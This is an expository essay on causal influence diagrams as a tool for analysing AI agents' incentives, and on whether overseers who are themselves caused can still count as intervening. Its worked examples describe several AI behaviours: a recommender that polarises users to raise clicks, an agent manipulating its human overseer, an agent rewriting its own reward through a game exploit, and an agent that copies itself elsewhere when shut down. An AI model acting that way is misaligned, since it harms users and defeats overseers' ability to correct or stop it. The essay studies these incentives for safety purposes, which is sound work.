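# Causal analysis of AI agents' incentives when interventions have causes of their own

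## Causal diagrams, agents and the assumption of an outside intervener

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others represent its objective. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out an agent's incentives, which are roughly the features of its surroundings that it would gain from knowing and those it would gain from changing. These incentives depend largely on which nodes the arrows connect and in which direction, so an analyst can often identify them before the agent is trained and without knowing how it works internally.

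Decision analysts originally developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, instead used them to predict what a machine learning system will do when engineers train it to maximise some objective. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces a parallel line of work from the multi-agent influence diagrams of Daphne Koller and Brian Milch to causal models of whole games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the method to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

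Incentive claims of this kind depend on what would happen if someone outside the system changed one thing in it and left the rest alone. But real interveners are part of the system. For example, a company that resets a recommendation algorithm's model of its users usually does so because of something the algorithm did.

### Seeing, doing and surgery on equations

*The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (Pearl, 2009) uses a circuit with two components to explain what it means to set a variable. A multiplier doubles its input, so Y = 2X. An adder then adds one, so Z = Y + 1. These are structural equations, with an effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. The matching causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here X → Y → Z. X is exogenous, meaning its value comes from outside the model. Y and Z are endogenous, because other variables in the model determine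 them. If X is 3, then Y is 6 and Z is 7.

Now suppose an engineer forces Y to 0. The multiplier no longer controls Y, so Pearl replaces the equation Y = 2X with Y = 0 and solves again. Z becomes 1, and X is still 3 because nothing has happened to it. Pearl calls replacing an equation in this way "surgery" on the equations.

An engineer who instead leaves the circuit alone and reads 0 on a meter at Y can infer that X is also 0, because the multiplier is still working. Observing Y = 0 and setting Y to 0 therefore support the same conclusion about Z but different conclusions about X.

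The modeller cannot draw this distinction from algebra alone. Rewriting the two equations as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1 does not change their solutions, but a circuit wired that way behaves differently. Forcing Y to 0 now makes X 0 as well and does not constrain Z. The modeller needs the graph to know which equation determines Y, and so which one to remove when forcing Y to a value.

The same difference appears in probabilities. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, rain always wets the grass, and the grass is wet for some other reason on 10 per cent of dry days. Someone who sees wet grass should put the chance of rain at 0.30 / 0.37, or about 81 per cent. Someone who wets the grass with a hose learns nothing about the weather, so the chance stays at 30 per cent. Pearl writes the first quantity as P(rain | wet) and the second as P(rain | do(wet)), where do(X = x) means setting X to x and cutting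 X off from its usual causes.

With probabilities included, a causal graph over variables X₁ to Xₙ breaks their joint distribution into one factor for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ, the variables with arrows into it. The operation do(Xᵢ = x) removes the factor for Xᵢ, fixes Xᵢ at x and leaves every other factor unchanged. A structural causal model, which Everitt and Carey's group use, also specifies a deterministic function for each endogenous variable and puts all the randomness into the exogenous ones.

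Setting a variable to a value is a hard intervention. A soft intervention changes the rule by which the variable gets its value. Swapping the doubling component for one that multiplies by five is a soft intervention. Y still depends on X, but now Y = 5X. Definitions differ on how much a soft intervention may change. Everitt and colleagues let it change the function but not the parents, whereas Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, also let it add or remove parents. The wider definition matters for AI oversight because an overseer who starts to watch an agent and adjusts some variable according to what she sees has given that variable a new parent.

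### Modularity and the missing arrow

All of this depends on modularity, the assumption that one causal rule can change without changing the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob on high, the meat comes out well done. If someone sets the flame to low by other means, say with kerosene and a match, then according to the model the meat will be rare and the gas level will stay the same. This prediction holds only if the new way of making the flame doesn't change how the meat's cooking depends on the flame.

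Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, call modularity foundational because the rules for calculating with the do-operator are unavailable without it. They also report a standing criticism, which they credit to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Many real systems have parts that people find useful to distinguish, but there may be no physically possible intervention that changes one part alone. A modeller can still cross out an equation for such a system on paper, but doing so may not correspond to anything in the world.

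Besides modularity, which concerns what an intervention does to the rest of the system, there is an assumption about where the intervention comes from. Pearl (1994) makes it visible in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*. He represents a possible intervention on X as an extra parent, F. X follows its usual causes when F is idle, and takes the value x when F takes the value do(x). The effect of the intervention can then be calculated by ordinary conditioning on F, and the result doesn't depend on the prior probability of each value of F.

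This method works because no arrow runs into F. Suppose the overseer steps in only when the agent does something odd, so that an arrow runs from the agent's action to F. Learning that F = do(x) would then be evidence about what the agent did, and conditioning on F would mix the consequences of the intervention with the reasons for it. The method would no longer distinguish seeing from doing.

Pearl's own example of tax policy shows that an intervener need not literally be an outsider. Governments raise and lower taxes in response to economic conditions and political pressure, so taxation is endogenous in the data economists use to build their models. When a government wants to compare two tax policies under the same economic conditions, the economist cuts that link and treats taxation as exogenous. The government is still part of the economy, but its reasons for setting taxes are irrelevant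 to the question being asked, and the economist can ignore them as long as they really don't affect the answer. Philosophers have made a similar point by separating intervention from human choice altogether; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as "an appropriately exogenous causal process", though it is hard to specify what makes a process "appropriately" exogenous.

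### Adding an agent

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which the modeller has sorted the nodes into three kinds. Chance nodes are ordinary variables. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and an arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent can observe that variable before choosing. Utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum the agent maximises.

One example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that recommends posts to a user. The user's original opinions shape the system's model of those opinions. The system observes this model and decides which posts to show. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and the posts and those later opinions together affect how often the user clicks, which is the utility node.

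A policy is the rule by which an agent turns observations into actions. A policy for a single decision is also called a decision rule. Suppose the recommender's model labels 40 per cent of users as keen on politics and the rest as not, and the recommender can show either political or apolitical posts. Users click on half of the posts that match their label and a fifth of those that do not. Always showing apolitical posts then yields 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38 clicks per post, and always showing political ones yields 0.32. Matching posts to each user's label yields 0.5, and doing the reverse yields 0.2. Matching is therefore the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility.

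In an influence diagram, every endogenous node except the decision node comes with an equation. The agent's policy supplies the missing one. Once a policy is specified, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and the do operation applies to it as usual. Incentives are defined by comparing such completed models with altered versions of them, for instance by checking whether an optimal agent's decision would differ if some variable took another value.

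### Three parties outside the graph

Incentive analysis places three parties beyond the edge of the diagram.

The agent is there because its decision node has no fixed rule. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, write that decisions are made "exogenously to the model". Yet an AI agent's policy has causes like anything else: training data, an optimisation algorithm, the engineers who stopped the training run when they did. (Research under the name of embedded agency studies what it is for an agent to reason as a part of the world it reasons about.)

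The diagram shows no causes for the designer's choice of utility node, although in practice designers revise objectives after seeing how agents behave. For example, *Agent Incentives* proposes removing the recommender's incentive to shift people's opinions by rewarding it for the clicks a separately trained model predicts instead of the clicks users make. If a designer adopts this proposal because last year's recommender inflamed its users, that recommender's behaviour is a cause of the new objective.

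The overseer sets variables by pressing the shutdown button or correcting the user model, and the formal definitions represent her only by the word "do". But she is also a natural target of influence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward, and Everitt and colleagues read this as an incentive to control the overseer's behaviour. To represent this incentive, an analyst has to draw the overseer's behaviour as a node in the graph. Any claim about what would happen if that node took another value then requires somebody else to set it.

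Adding more people to the diagram therefore helps only up to a point, and in a model of the entire universe, as Pearl remarked, interventions disappear. Somebody has to choose where the model ends, and they can choose wrongly. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues mentions a demonstration that the right sequence of moves can make the Super Mario game environment run arbitrary code. An agent that found such a sequence could in principle rewrite its own reward. The designer would naturally draw a diagram with no arrow from the agent's moves to the reward function, which would wrongly imply that the moves cannot affect it.

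An actor is causally embedded if it is part of the system under study and other things in that system cause its actions. The agent, the designer and the overseer are all causally embedded. An analyst may derive an incentive claim from a diagram in which the policy, the objective and the setting of variables all come from outside the system. If they come from inside it, does the claim still hold, hold only after the analyst repairs the model, or fail?

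### Meaning, prediction and safety argument

"Hold" can mean three things here, which one example can separate. A question-answering system is asked what a share will cost in a week. If traders read the answer, it moves the price, so a system rewarded for accuracy can gain from self-fulfilling prophecies. Stuart Armstrong's proposed remedy, which the 2019 paper analyses, is a coin flip. On heads, people read the answer and the system's reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads it, and a week later a machine compares the answer with the actual price and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The system therefore can't influence the world when it has a reason to.

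The claim about tails concerns a graph in which someone has cut the arrow from the answer to the world. Cutting the arrow is always mathematically valid, but the claim applies to an actual office only if the process that determines whether people read the answer does not depend on the answer. A coin flip meets this condition. If a manager instead glances at each answer before deciding whether to circulate it, the claim no longer describes how that office works.

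**Prediction.** In the 2019 paper, incentives are meant to predict behaviour, and *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, recommends the approach partly because it does not require a full understanding of a system's internal workings. A meaningful claim about incentives can still predict badly. For example, the 2019 paper notes that the analysis assumes perfect rationality and a correct diagram, and that incentives often depend on the agent's beliefs as much as on the facts. A system that wrongly believes traders see its answers on tails may keep issuing prophecies. According to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an incentive that does not enter the agent's decision problem has no effect on behaviour, however anyone describes it. Prediction can also succeed where the meaning of a claim is in doubt. Someone who had watched the manager's office for a year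 might forecast its answers quite well from past records, with no view about what would happen if a coin were used.

In *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues hope that causal methods can help answer questions such as what makes an AI system safe enough to deploy and what evidence would show it. Such safety arguments usually claim that an agent has no incentive to influence some variable because the diagram has no path by which the agent could profit from doing so. They therefore depend on the missing arrows being truly absent. A superfluous arrow makes the analyst too cautious, but one overlooked arrow can void the guarantee. The arrows must also stay absent for as long as the system runs, whatever changes its designers and overseers make in response to it. Suppose the staff respect the coin on 99 tails out of 100 and break the rule only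 when an answer looks alarming. A forecaster would lose little accuracy by ignoring the exception, but the safety argument would fail, because alarming answers are the ones most likely to move the market.

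## What it means for an agent to have an incentive

A safety argument that an agent has no incentive to influence some variable needs a definition of "incentive" that an analyst can check against a diagram. Everitt and colleagues define four types of incentive in *Agent Incentives*. Value of information concerns which variables an agent would gain from knowing, and response incentives concern which variables its decision reacts to. Value of control and instrumental control incentives both concern what the agent would gain from changing.

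A simple recommender illustrates all of them. It shows each user either polarising or neutral posts. Polarising posts make the user's opinions extreme with probability 0.6, and neutral posts do so with probability 0.2. Extreme users click on 70 per cent of posts and other users on 40 per cent. The diagram is a single chain, posts → opinion → clicks, with posts as the decision node and clicks as the utility node. Polarising posts get an average of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58 clicks per post, and neutral posts get 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46, so an optimal recommender shows polarising posts.

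### Information the agent could use

Suppose now that only half the users react in this way. Call them suggestible. The other half are contrary: polarising posts make them extreme with probability 0.2 and neutral posts with probability 0.6. A recommender that can't tell the two types apart gets 0.52 clicks per post whatever it shows. One that could see each user's type would get 0.58. The user's type therefore has value of information, which in general means that

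V(with X → D) > V(without X → D)

Here V is the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve, and X → D is the arrow that lets the agent observe X before making decision D. The definition doesn't cover consequences of D, because adding an arrow from them back to D would create a loop.

The graphical test for value of information uses d-separation, a criterion for whether learning one variable could reveal anything about another to someone who already knows certain others. Information can travel along arrows in either direction, which is why wet grass is evidence of rain. A variable the observer already knows blocks a path if it is in the middle of a chain or is a common cause of two others on that path. A common effect of two variables blocks a path unless the observer knows that effect or something downstream of it. For example, rain and the use of a garden hose are unrelated until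 someone notices that the grass is wet, after which ruling out rain makes the hose more likely. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked.

A graph admits value of information for X if and only if, after the arrow X → D is added, X is d-connected to at least one utility node downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations. The user's type meets this condition because the path type → opinion → clicks is open.

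Suppose the recommender also sees a label that gives the user's type correctly 90 per cent of the time. Following the label yields 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.568 clicks, so seeing the type itself would add another 0.012. A recommender that already saw the type would gain nothing from the label. The arrow from such a useless observation into the decision is called nonrequisite, and deleting every nonrequisite arrow gives the minimal reduction of the graph. An agent can always act optimally using only the remaining observations.

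### Changes the decision reacts to

A policy responds to X if there is some value x, and some setting ε of the exogenous variables, for which

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

D(ε) is the decision the agent makes in background conditions ε, and D_x(ε) is the decision it makes in the same conditions after do(X = x). A policy responds to X if these two decisions differ for some x and ε. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D, which is a path that follows the arrows forwards.

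In the recommender, type → label → posts is a path of this kind. Changing a user from suggestible to contrary would usually change the label, and with it the posts. The type therefore has a response incentive, even though the recommender never observes it.

A variable can have either value of information or a response incentive without the other, as Everitt and colleagues show with a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their example, an applicant's race affects which high school they attend, and the school affects their education and so their grades. If the predictor sees the school, race has no value of information, because it adds nothing to what the school already reveals, but the graph admits a response incentive on race by way of the school. If the university withholds the school from the predictor, knowing an applicant's race would help it predict grades, but the graph admits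 no response incentive on race, because no path leads from race to the prediction.

The example matters for fairness because the paper proves that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that some decisions would have been different had the attribute been different. In safety work, designers often want a response incentive, since a system with no incentive to respond to its shutdown button may well ignore it. But the definition requires only some response, so an agent that copied itself elsewhere when the button was pressed would satisfy it as well as one that stopped.

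### Control, possible and impossible

A variable X has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing the rule that produces X as well as its own policy:

max over π of E[U | π] < max over π and g of E[U | π, g]

U is total utility, π is a policy, and g is a soft intervention on X, which is a new rule for setting X from the same parents. The graph admits value of control if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node.

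In the version with labels, a recommender that could make every user extreme would raise clicks from 0.568 to 0.7. Making the labels perfectly accurate would raise clicks to 0.58, as would making every user suggestible. Opinions, labels and types therefore all have value of control, but of these three, the recommender's posts can affect only opinions.

An instrumental control incentive leaves such cases out. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, in which one hypothetical supplies the input to another. X_d is the value X would take if the decision were d. U(X_d) is the utility that would follow if X took that value while everything else went on under the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given observations o, if for every optimal policy π some decision d makes

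E[U(X_d) | π, o] ≠ E[U | π, o]

When the recommender has only suggestible users, its optimal policy shows polarising posts and gets a click rate of 0.58. Let d be the decision to show neutral posts. The left-hand side is the click rate of users who see polarising posts but hold the opinions they would have had after seeing neutral posts, which is 0.46. The difference of 0.12 is the whole advantage of polarising posts, so all of that advantage comes from their effect on users' opinions.

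The nesting matters more when the decision also affects utility by a second route. Suppose polarising posts also have catchier headlines, which add 0.05 clicks per post whatever the user's opinions. Switching from neutral to polarising posts now gains 0.17 clicks per post, but the two sides of the formula are 0.51 and 0.63, so they still differ by the 0.12 due to opinion. In a later explainer, Everitt and colleagues describe the construction as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, X has an instrumental control incentive.

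The graphical criterion is a directed path from D through X to a utility node. Rewarding predicted clicks, the redesign mentioned earlier, removes that path as long as the prediction is based on the user's original opinion, because opinions after the posts no longer affect the score. If headlines make no difference, the prediction for a user who started out moderate is 0.4 for both polarising and neutral posts, so the advantage of 0.12 disappears.

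### Sound and complete criteria

Many models can share one graph, because the graph shows which variables depend on which but leaves out the numbers. The criteria therefore concern whether a graph "admits" an incentive, meaning that at least one model with that graph has it. A criterion is sound if it rules out only incentives that no model with that graph has, and complete if it rules out all such incentives. A sound and complete criterion therefore rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone.

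The criterion for instrumental control incentives can be proved sound by considering two cases. If no directed path leads from D to X, then X_d equals X for every d. If none leads from X to the utility nodes, changing X does not affect utility. The two sides of the formula are therefore equal in both cases. To prove completeness, take any graph with a directed path from D through X to a utility node, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all variables off the path to 0. If D can be 0 or 1, utility equals D and the optimal agent chooses 1. If X instead takes the value it would have under the decision 0, utility is 0, so this model has the incentive.

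Completeness was harder to prove for value of information. An observation can be statistically linked to utility without affecting average utility, for instance if it only reveals how much clicks will vary. Such an observation is useless to an agent that maximises expected utility. *Agent Incentives* identifies this gap in an earlier attempted proof by Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen, and closes it by constructing a model in which the observation increases the agent's expected utility.

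A negative result is therefore much stronger than a positive one. The chain posts → opinion → clicks admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion, but the incentive would not exist if extreme and moderate users clicked equally often. The criteria also don't measure strength, so they don't distinguish an incentive worth 0.12 clicks from one worth a millionth of a click.

### Why the definitions changed

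The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues defined two concepts, "observation incentives" and "intervention incentives", which amount to positive value of information and positive value of control. Its main example is a system that recommends a daily calorie intake from a fitness tracker's step count. The system has an intervention incentive on the user's physical activity, which affects fitness directly, and on the tracker's firmware, because a more accurate step count would allow better recommendations.

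Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that these definitions overstate what shapes an agent's behaviour. Under them, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so, and a pilot has an incentive to observe the altitude even when the altimeter is broken beyond repair. The 2020 paper therefore introduced response incentives, which require a path from the variable to the decision, and "control incentives", which require a path from the decision to the variable. *Agent Incentives* kept all four concepts, restored the traditional decision-analysis names of the two older ones, and renamed control incentives "instrumental control incentives".

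The older concepts are still useful because diagrams can be wrong. According to the 2019 paper, if an agent can't affect a variable, then an intervention incentive on it, read literally, has no more consequences than a wish for weaker gravity. But the agent may find a route that the diagram omits, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards. Value of control identifies the variables an agent would exploit if it found such a route.

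### Who sets the variable

Each definition compares two versions of a model, and someone or something has to account for the difference between them.

| Concept | What changes | Who changes it | Must anyone be able to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The arrow from X to the decision; no variable takes a set value | The modeller, before the agent chooses its policy | No |
| Response incentive | X takes the value x | An unnamed outsider, after the agent has fixed its policy | No |
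| Value of control | The rule that produces X | The agent, along with its policy | No; X may be out of its reach |
| Instrumental control incentive | X takes the value it would have had under another decision | The modeller, by means of an imaginary second copy of the agent's decision | The decision must affect X, but nobody need be able to isolate that effect |

None of the four definitions requires that anyone can actually make the change, so they make sense even for a system that nobody can intervene on. On a real system, an engineer can test for value of information by retraining the recommender with an extra input, and for a response incentive by altering a label after training and watching what the recommender shows. But nobody can show a user polarising posts and leave her with the opinions that neutral posts would have produced. If posts affect clicks only through opinion, a randomised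 comparison of the two kinds of post still gives the 0.12. When the catchy headlines also affect clicks, the comparison gives 0.17, and the engineer needs another way to separate the two routes.

In the definition of a response incentive, an unnamed outsider sets the variable. For a shutdown button, the overseer sets it in practice, and some of her reasons for pressing the button may involve the agent. The definition leaves these reasons out, so it covers only how the agent would react to a press that had no cause within the model.

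### Same data, different incentives

An appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows that three of the four incentive concepts can't be identified from data alone, even with complete records of what happens under every policy. It compares two diagrams of a decision D, a variable X and a utility U. X affects U in the true diagram, but the other has no arrow from X to U. For example, suppose D can be 0 or 1, while X and U can be 0, 1 or 2. X copies D in both diagrams, and U copies X in the true one and D in the other. All three variables then always agree, whatever policy the agent follows, so the joint distribution is the same in both diagrams. In the true diagram, the agent gets a utility of 1 by way of X, so X has an instrumental control incentive. The agent would get 2 if it could also choose the rule that produces X, so X also has value of control, whereas in the other diagram X has neither.

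The same point applies to response incentives, as a second pair of diagrams shows. In the true diagram, Y causes X, which the agent observes. The alternative diagram reverses that arrow and adjusts the probabilities so that the joint distribution stays the same under every policy. Y then affects nothing, so it cannot have a response incentive or value of control.

Both false diagrams count as causal under a weaker standard that David Heckerman and Ross Shachter proposed in the 1990s. It requires, roughly, that every variable the decision can affect appears downstream of it, and it constrains the other arrows very little. That is enough for decision analysis, because a person choosing between options only needs to know what will follow from each one. An incentive claim also depends on what would follow if some other variable changed, so every arrow has to be causal. Everitt and colleagues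 note that one way to reconcile the two standards is to give every variable its own decision node as a parent. In effect, the analyst imagines a person at each node who can decide its value.

Value of information is the only one of the four concepts whose criterion works even if the diagram is not causal. It concerns only what an observation reveals about the consequences of a decision, so doubts about interventions should affect it least.

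### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Scoring posts against the user's original opinion removes the instrumental control incentive on opinion. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, a forum post about the 2020 version of this proposal, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argued that this scoring may not remove the manipulation.

Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to increase their spending. A newcomer who loses to a skilled opponent with an expensive weapon may decide that the weapon won the match and buy one. To prevent this, the designer scores each match by the purchases the player would have made had they kept their original ranking of the weapons, all else being equal.

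Suppose the expensive weapon is a flashy sword that is no better than a plain one. The newcomer learns the same thing about how to play from losing to either sword, and only the ranking differs. The redesign then works as intended, because a player with the original ranking would buy the cheaper sword.

Now suppose that the flashy weapon is a mace. A newcomer who loses to it starts to overrate maces and to learn how to use one. In the system's data, players with sword knowledge and the original ranking buy the sword, and players with mace knowledge and the inflated ranking buy the mace. No player in the data has mace knowledge and the original ranking, which is the case the designer wants the system to consider. The system may learn that the ranking drives purchases or that knowledge does, since both fit the data perfectly. If it learns that knowledge does, restoring the original ranking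 doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps matching newcomers with mace-wielders.

This is the problem of the two diagrams again. Ranking and knowledge change together under every policy the system tries, so its records can't show which of them affects purchases. More data might help, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that the players who supply the missing combination of ranking and knowledge may be unusual. An artist might keep the original ranking and buy the mace for its looks, and the system would then base its plans for every player on the artist's behavior.

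A co-author of the 2020 paper replied in the comments, agreeing that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect, and said the new word "instrumental" was meant to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The co-author accepted that there might be "some interesting subtleties" there. Carey and colleagues had warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy.

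The objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it weakens the inference from "no instrumental control incentive on X" to "X is safe from the agent". In Armstrong and Gorman's more detailed diagram, the player's knowledge lies on a path from the choice of opponent to the predicted purchases, so the graph still admits an instrumental control incentive on knowledge. An analyst who checks only the ranking will correctly find no incentive on it, but will miss the one on knowledge.

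That step can fail even if the system's predictions are perfect. Suppose a moderate user would click on polarising posts 42 per cent of the time and on neutral ones 40 per cent, only because the polarising ones are better written. The redesigned recommender shows the polarising posts for that reason, and 60 per cent of its users become extreme instead of 20 per cent. For such cases, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, added the concept of an impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether or not that influence serves the agent's objective.

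The redesign can still do some good, as another commenter showed with a recommender that suggests five posts in a row. A user clicks on each suggested cat post with probability 0.5 and leaves the site otherwise. The first panda post attracts a click with probability only 0.4, but clicking on it changes the user's opinion of pandas, and they then click on every later panda post. Five panda posts yield 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows pandas. A recommender that uses the user's original opinion of pandas estimates only about 0.66 clicks from five panda posts, so it shows cats and avoids the strategy that depends on changing the user's mind.

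The same commenter doubted that a company could build the necessary model of original opinions. Carey and colleagues had suggested either assuming that posts don't influence one another's clicks or training the model on a single post per user. The commenter pointed out that the assumption is false in practice and that using one post per user throws away most of the data.

Armstrong and Gorman preferred hypotheticals about a random future event, such as one that triggers a change of objective. The agent's present decisions carry no information about such an event, so there is no proxy for it. Armstrong's coin flip for question-answering systems is safe for the same reason.

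### What the definitions take for granted

Researchers still use the diagrams. Carey's thesis uses them to model the safe shutdown of AI systems, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* used them more recently, in 2026. Any result from the single-decision criteria depends on the same four assumptions.

The graph has to be correct. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is easier to achieve for AI systems than it sounds, because many of the arrows follow from how the designer built the agent and its objective. But the arrows that matter in the recommender run through users' minds, and these don't follow from the design. The model also treats the exogenous variables as independent, so the analyst has to draw in any shared cause. For example, if a news event both makes users more extreme and prompts the company to reset its model of them, the graph needs a node for that event.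 Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that causal diagrams don't handle causal relationships that change over time well, and such relationships will often be present when a system's overseers and designers react to it.

The objective has to be settled in advance, because the utility node stays fixed while the agent's policy varies. This rules out a designer who revises the objective in response to the agent.

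The agent also has to be optimal. Claims about response and instrumental control incentives apply to every optimal policy, but a trained system may not have found one. If a recommender tried very few polarising posts during training, it might never discover the extra 0.12 clicks. Carey and colleagues ask only that the agent be "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals, which is a reasonable guide for prediction but weaker than the optimality that the proofs assume. The optimality assumption should generally become more accurate as AI systems become more capable, at least for objectives that their training actually rewards.

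Finally, the criteria cover a single decision. An analyst can still apply them to a long task by treating the choice of a policy as one decision made at the start. According to the later explainer by Everitt and colleagues, the analyst then can't tell which step of the task an incentive belongs to. This approach doesn't work with several agents, so the analyst has to hold every other agent's policy fixed, which can give the wrong answer. For example, extra information can never hurt an optimal agent acting alone, but it can hurt one whose rival knows about it and plays more cautiously.

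The single-decision criterion can miss a real incentive. In actor-critic training, a common reinforcement learning method, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the critic's utility is its accuracy in predicting reward. Actions affect the state of the world and so the reward, but in the diagram no arrow leads from the state to the actor's score. By the criterion, then, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. Yet the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic keeps adjusting its scores to match the reward. The criterion misses this because it holds the critic's scoring rule fixed. The explainer recommends using the criterion only when no other rule in the system adapts to the change in question. An analyst can check this with a mechanised graph, in which those rules have their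 own nodes.

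## What makes a caused manipulation count as an intervention

In the definition of a response incentive, an unnamed outsider sets a variable, but nobody who oversees a real AI system is an outsider. A sceptic could turn this into an argument against incentive claims in general:

1. A claim about an agent's incentives is a claim about what would happen under an intervention.
2. An intervention comes from outside the causal system.
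3. Nothing is outside the causal system, because agents, designers and overseers all have causes.
4. Therefore there are no interventions, and claims about incentives are empty.

The first premise is true of every incentive concept except value of information. The third premise is true if being outside means having no causes, since even a coin lands as it does because of how somebody threw it. Most of the dispute is therefore about the second premise, and whether an intervention has to be outside in that sense. The sceptic also tacitly assumes that a claim about an intervention nobody can make is empty.

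### Woodward's four conditions

The philosopher James Woodward defines an intervention without mentioning outsiders. His definition concerns a manipulation I, the variable X that it changes, and an outcome Y that X may or may not affect. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

- **M1.** I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.
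- **M2.** I does not affect Y by any route that avoids X.
- **M3.** No cause of I affects Y by a route that avoids X.
- **M4.** I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

Suppose a company wants to know whether resetting its recommender's model of a user changes how often she clicks. I is an engineer's reset command, X is the model and Y is the number of clicks. M1 fails if part of the old model survives the reset. M2 and M4 exclude commands with side effects on clicks, such as one that also sends the user a notification. Users with extreme opinions click more anyway, so M3 fails if the engineer resets the models of users whose opinions have become extreme.

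A manipulation counts as an intervention only with respect to a particular outcome. A reset that fails M3 for clicks could still be an intervention with respect to the system's storage use, as long as extreme users don't take up more storage than others.

None of the conditions requires I to be uncaused. The engineer may have reset this user's model because a timetable listed it for Tuesday, and a manager may have written the timetable because of a budget meeting. This history does not disqualify the reset as an intervention if nothing in it affects the user's clicks in some other way.

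### Free acts and natural experiments

Another view is that an action is an intervention because somebody freely chose it. In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price built their agency theory of causation on this idea. According to the theory, A causes a distinct event B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They count A as a cause of B if the probability of B, supposing that A comes about through a free act, is higher than the ordinary probability of B.

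Menzies and Price's theory is meant to handle cases like the barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so the needle predicts storms without causing them. Suppose the pressure is low on 30 per cent of days, and storms follow 80 per cent of those days and 10 per cent of the others. If an experimenter moves the needle according to a coin toss, storms follow 31 per cent of the time wherever she puts it, so the correlation disappears, as Menzies and Price would expect.

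But she might check the pressure first and freely choose to set the needle to match. Storms then follow 80 per cent of the days she sets it low and 10 per cent of the others, although the needle still has no effect on the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this can happen whether "free" means unforced or not determined by earlier causes. Her act fails M3 because air pressure influences both her choice and the storm. Menzies and Price could add that the act must not be correlated with other causes, but this requirement has little to do with freedom.

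An intervention also doesn't require a free act. Suppose lightning cuts the power to some of a company's servers and stops the AI tasks running on them. Nobody chose to stop those tasks, but the company can still learn what stopping a task does by comparing the affected servers with the rest, provided that both groups were running the same mix of tasks and the power cut affected the outcome only by stopping tasks. Scientists call such an event a natural experiment.

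A caused manipulation can therefore count as an intervention, but only if it shares no cause with the outcome. This undermines the sceptic's argument, in which "outside" has two senses. If it means "uncaused", the second premise is false. If it means "free of causes shared with the outcome", the second premise is roughly right, but the third is false because coins, timetables and power cuts are often outside in that sense.

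### An overseer who halts tasks

Overseers are rarely as indifferent as coins. Suppose an overseer watches an AI agent and can halt any of its tasks. Of these tasks, 20 per cent are hazardous. She halts 90 per cent of the hazardous tasks and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the safe ones. Over 10,000 tasks, her log looks like this:

| Type of task | Tasks | Harmful outcomes | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
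| Hazardous, halted | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |
| Hazardous, not halted | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Safe, halted | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Safe, not halted | 7,200 | 144 | 2% |

Harm follows 196 of the 2,600 halts (7.5 per cent) and 244 of the 7,400 tasks she leaves alone (3.3 per cent). These totals don't show that halting a task more than doubles the risk, because about 69 per cent of the tasks she halts are hazardous, compared with 2.7 per cent of the others. Hazard makes her more likely to halt a task and also makes harm more likely by a route that doesn't pass through the halt, so her halts fail M3.

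The manager can correct for this by calculating the harm rate separately for hazardous and safe tasks, and then weighting each rate by that type's share of all tasks:

P(harm | do(halt)) = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036

P(harm | do(no halt)) = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116

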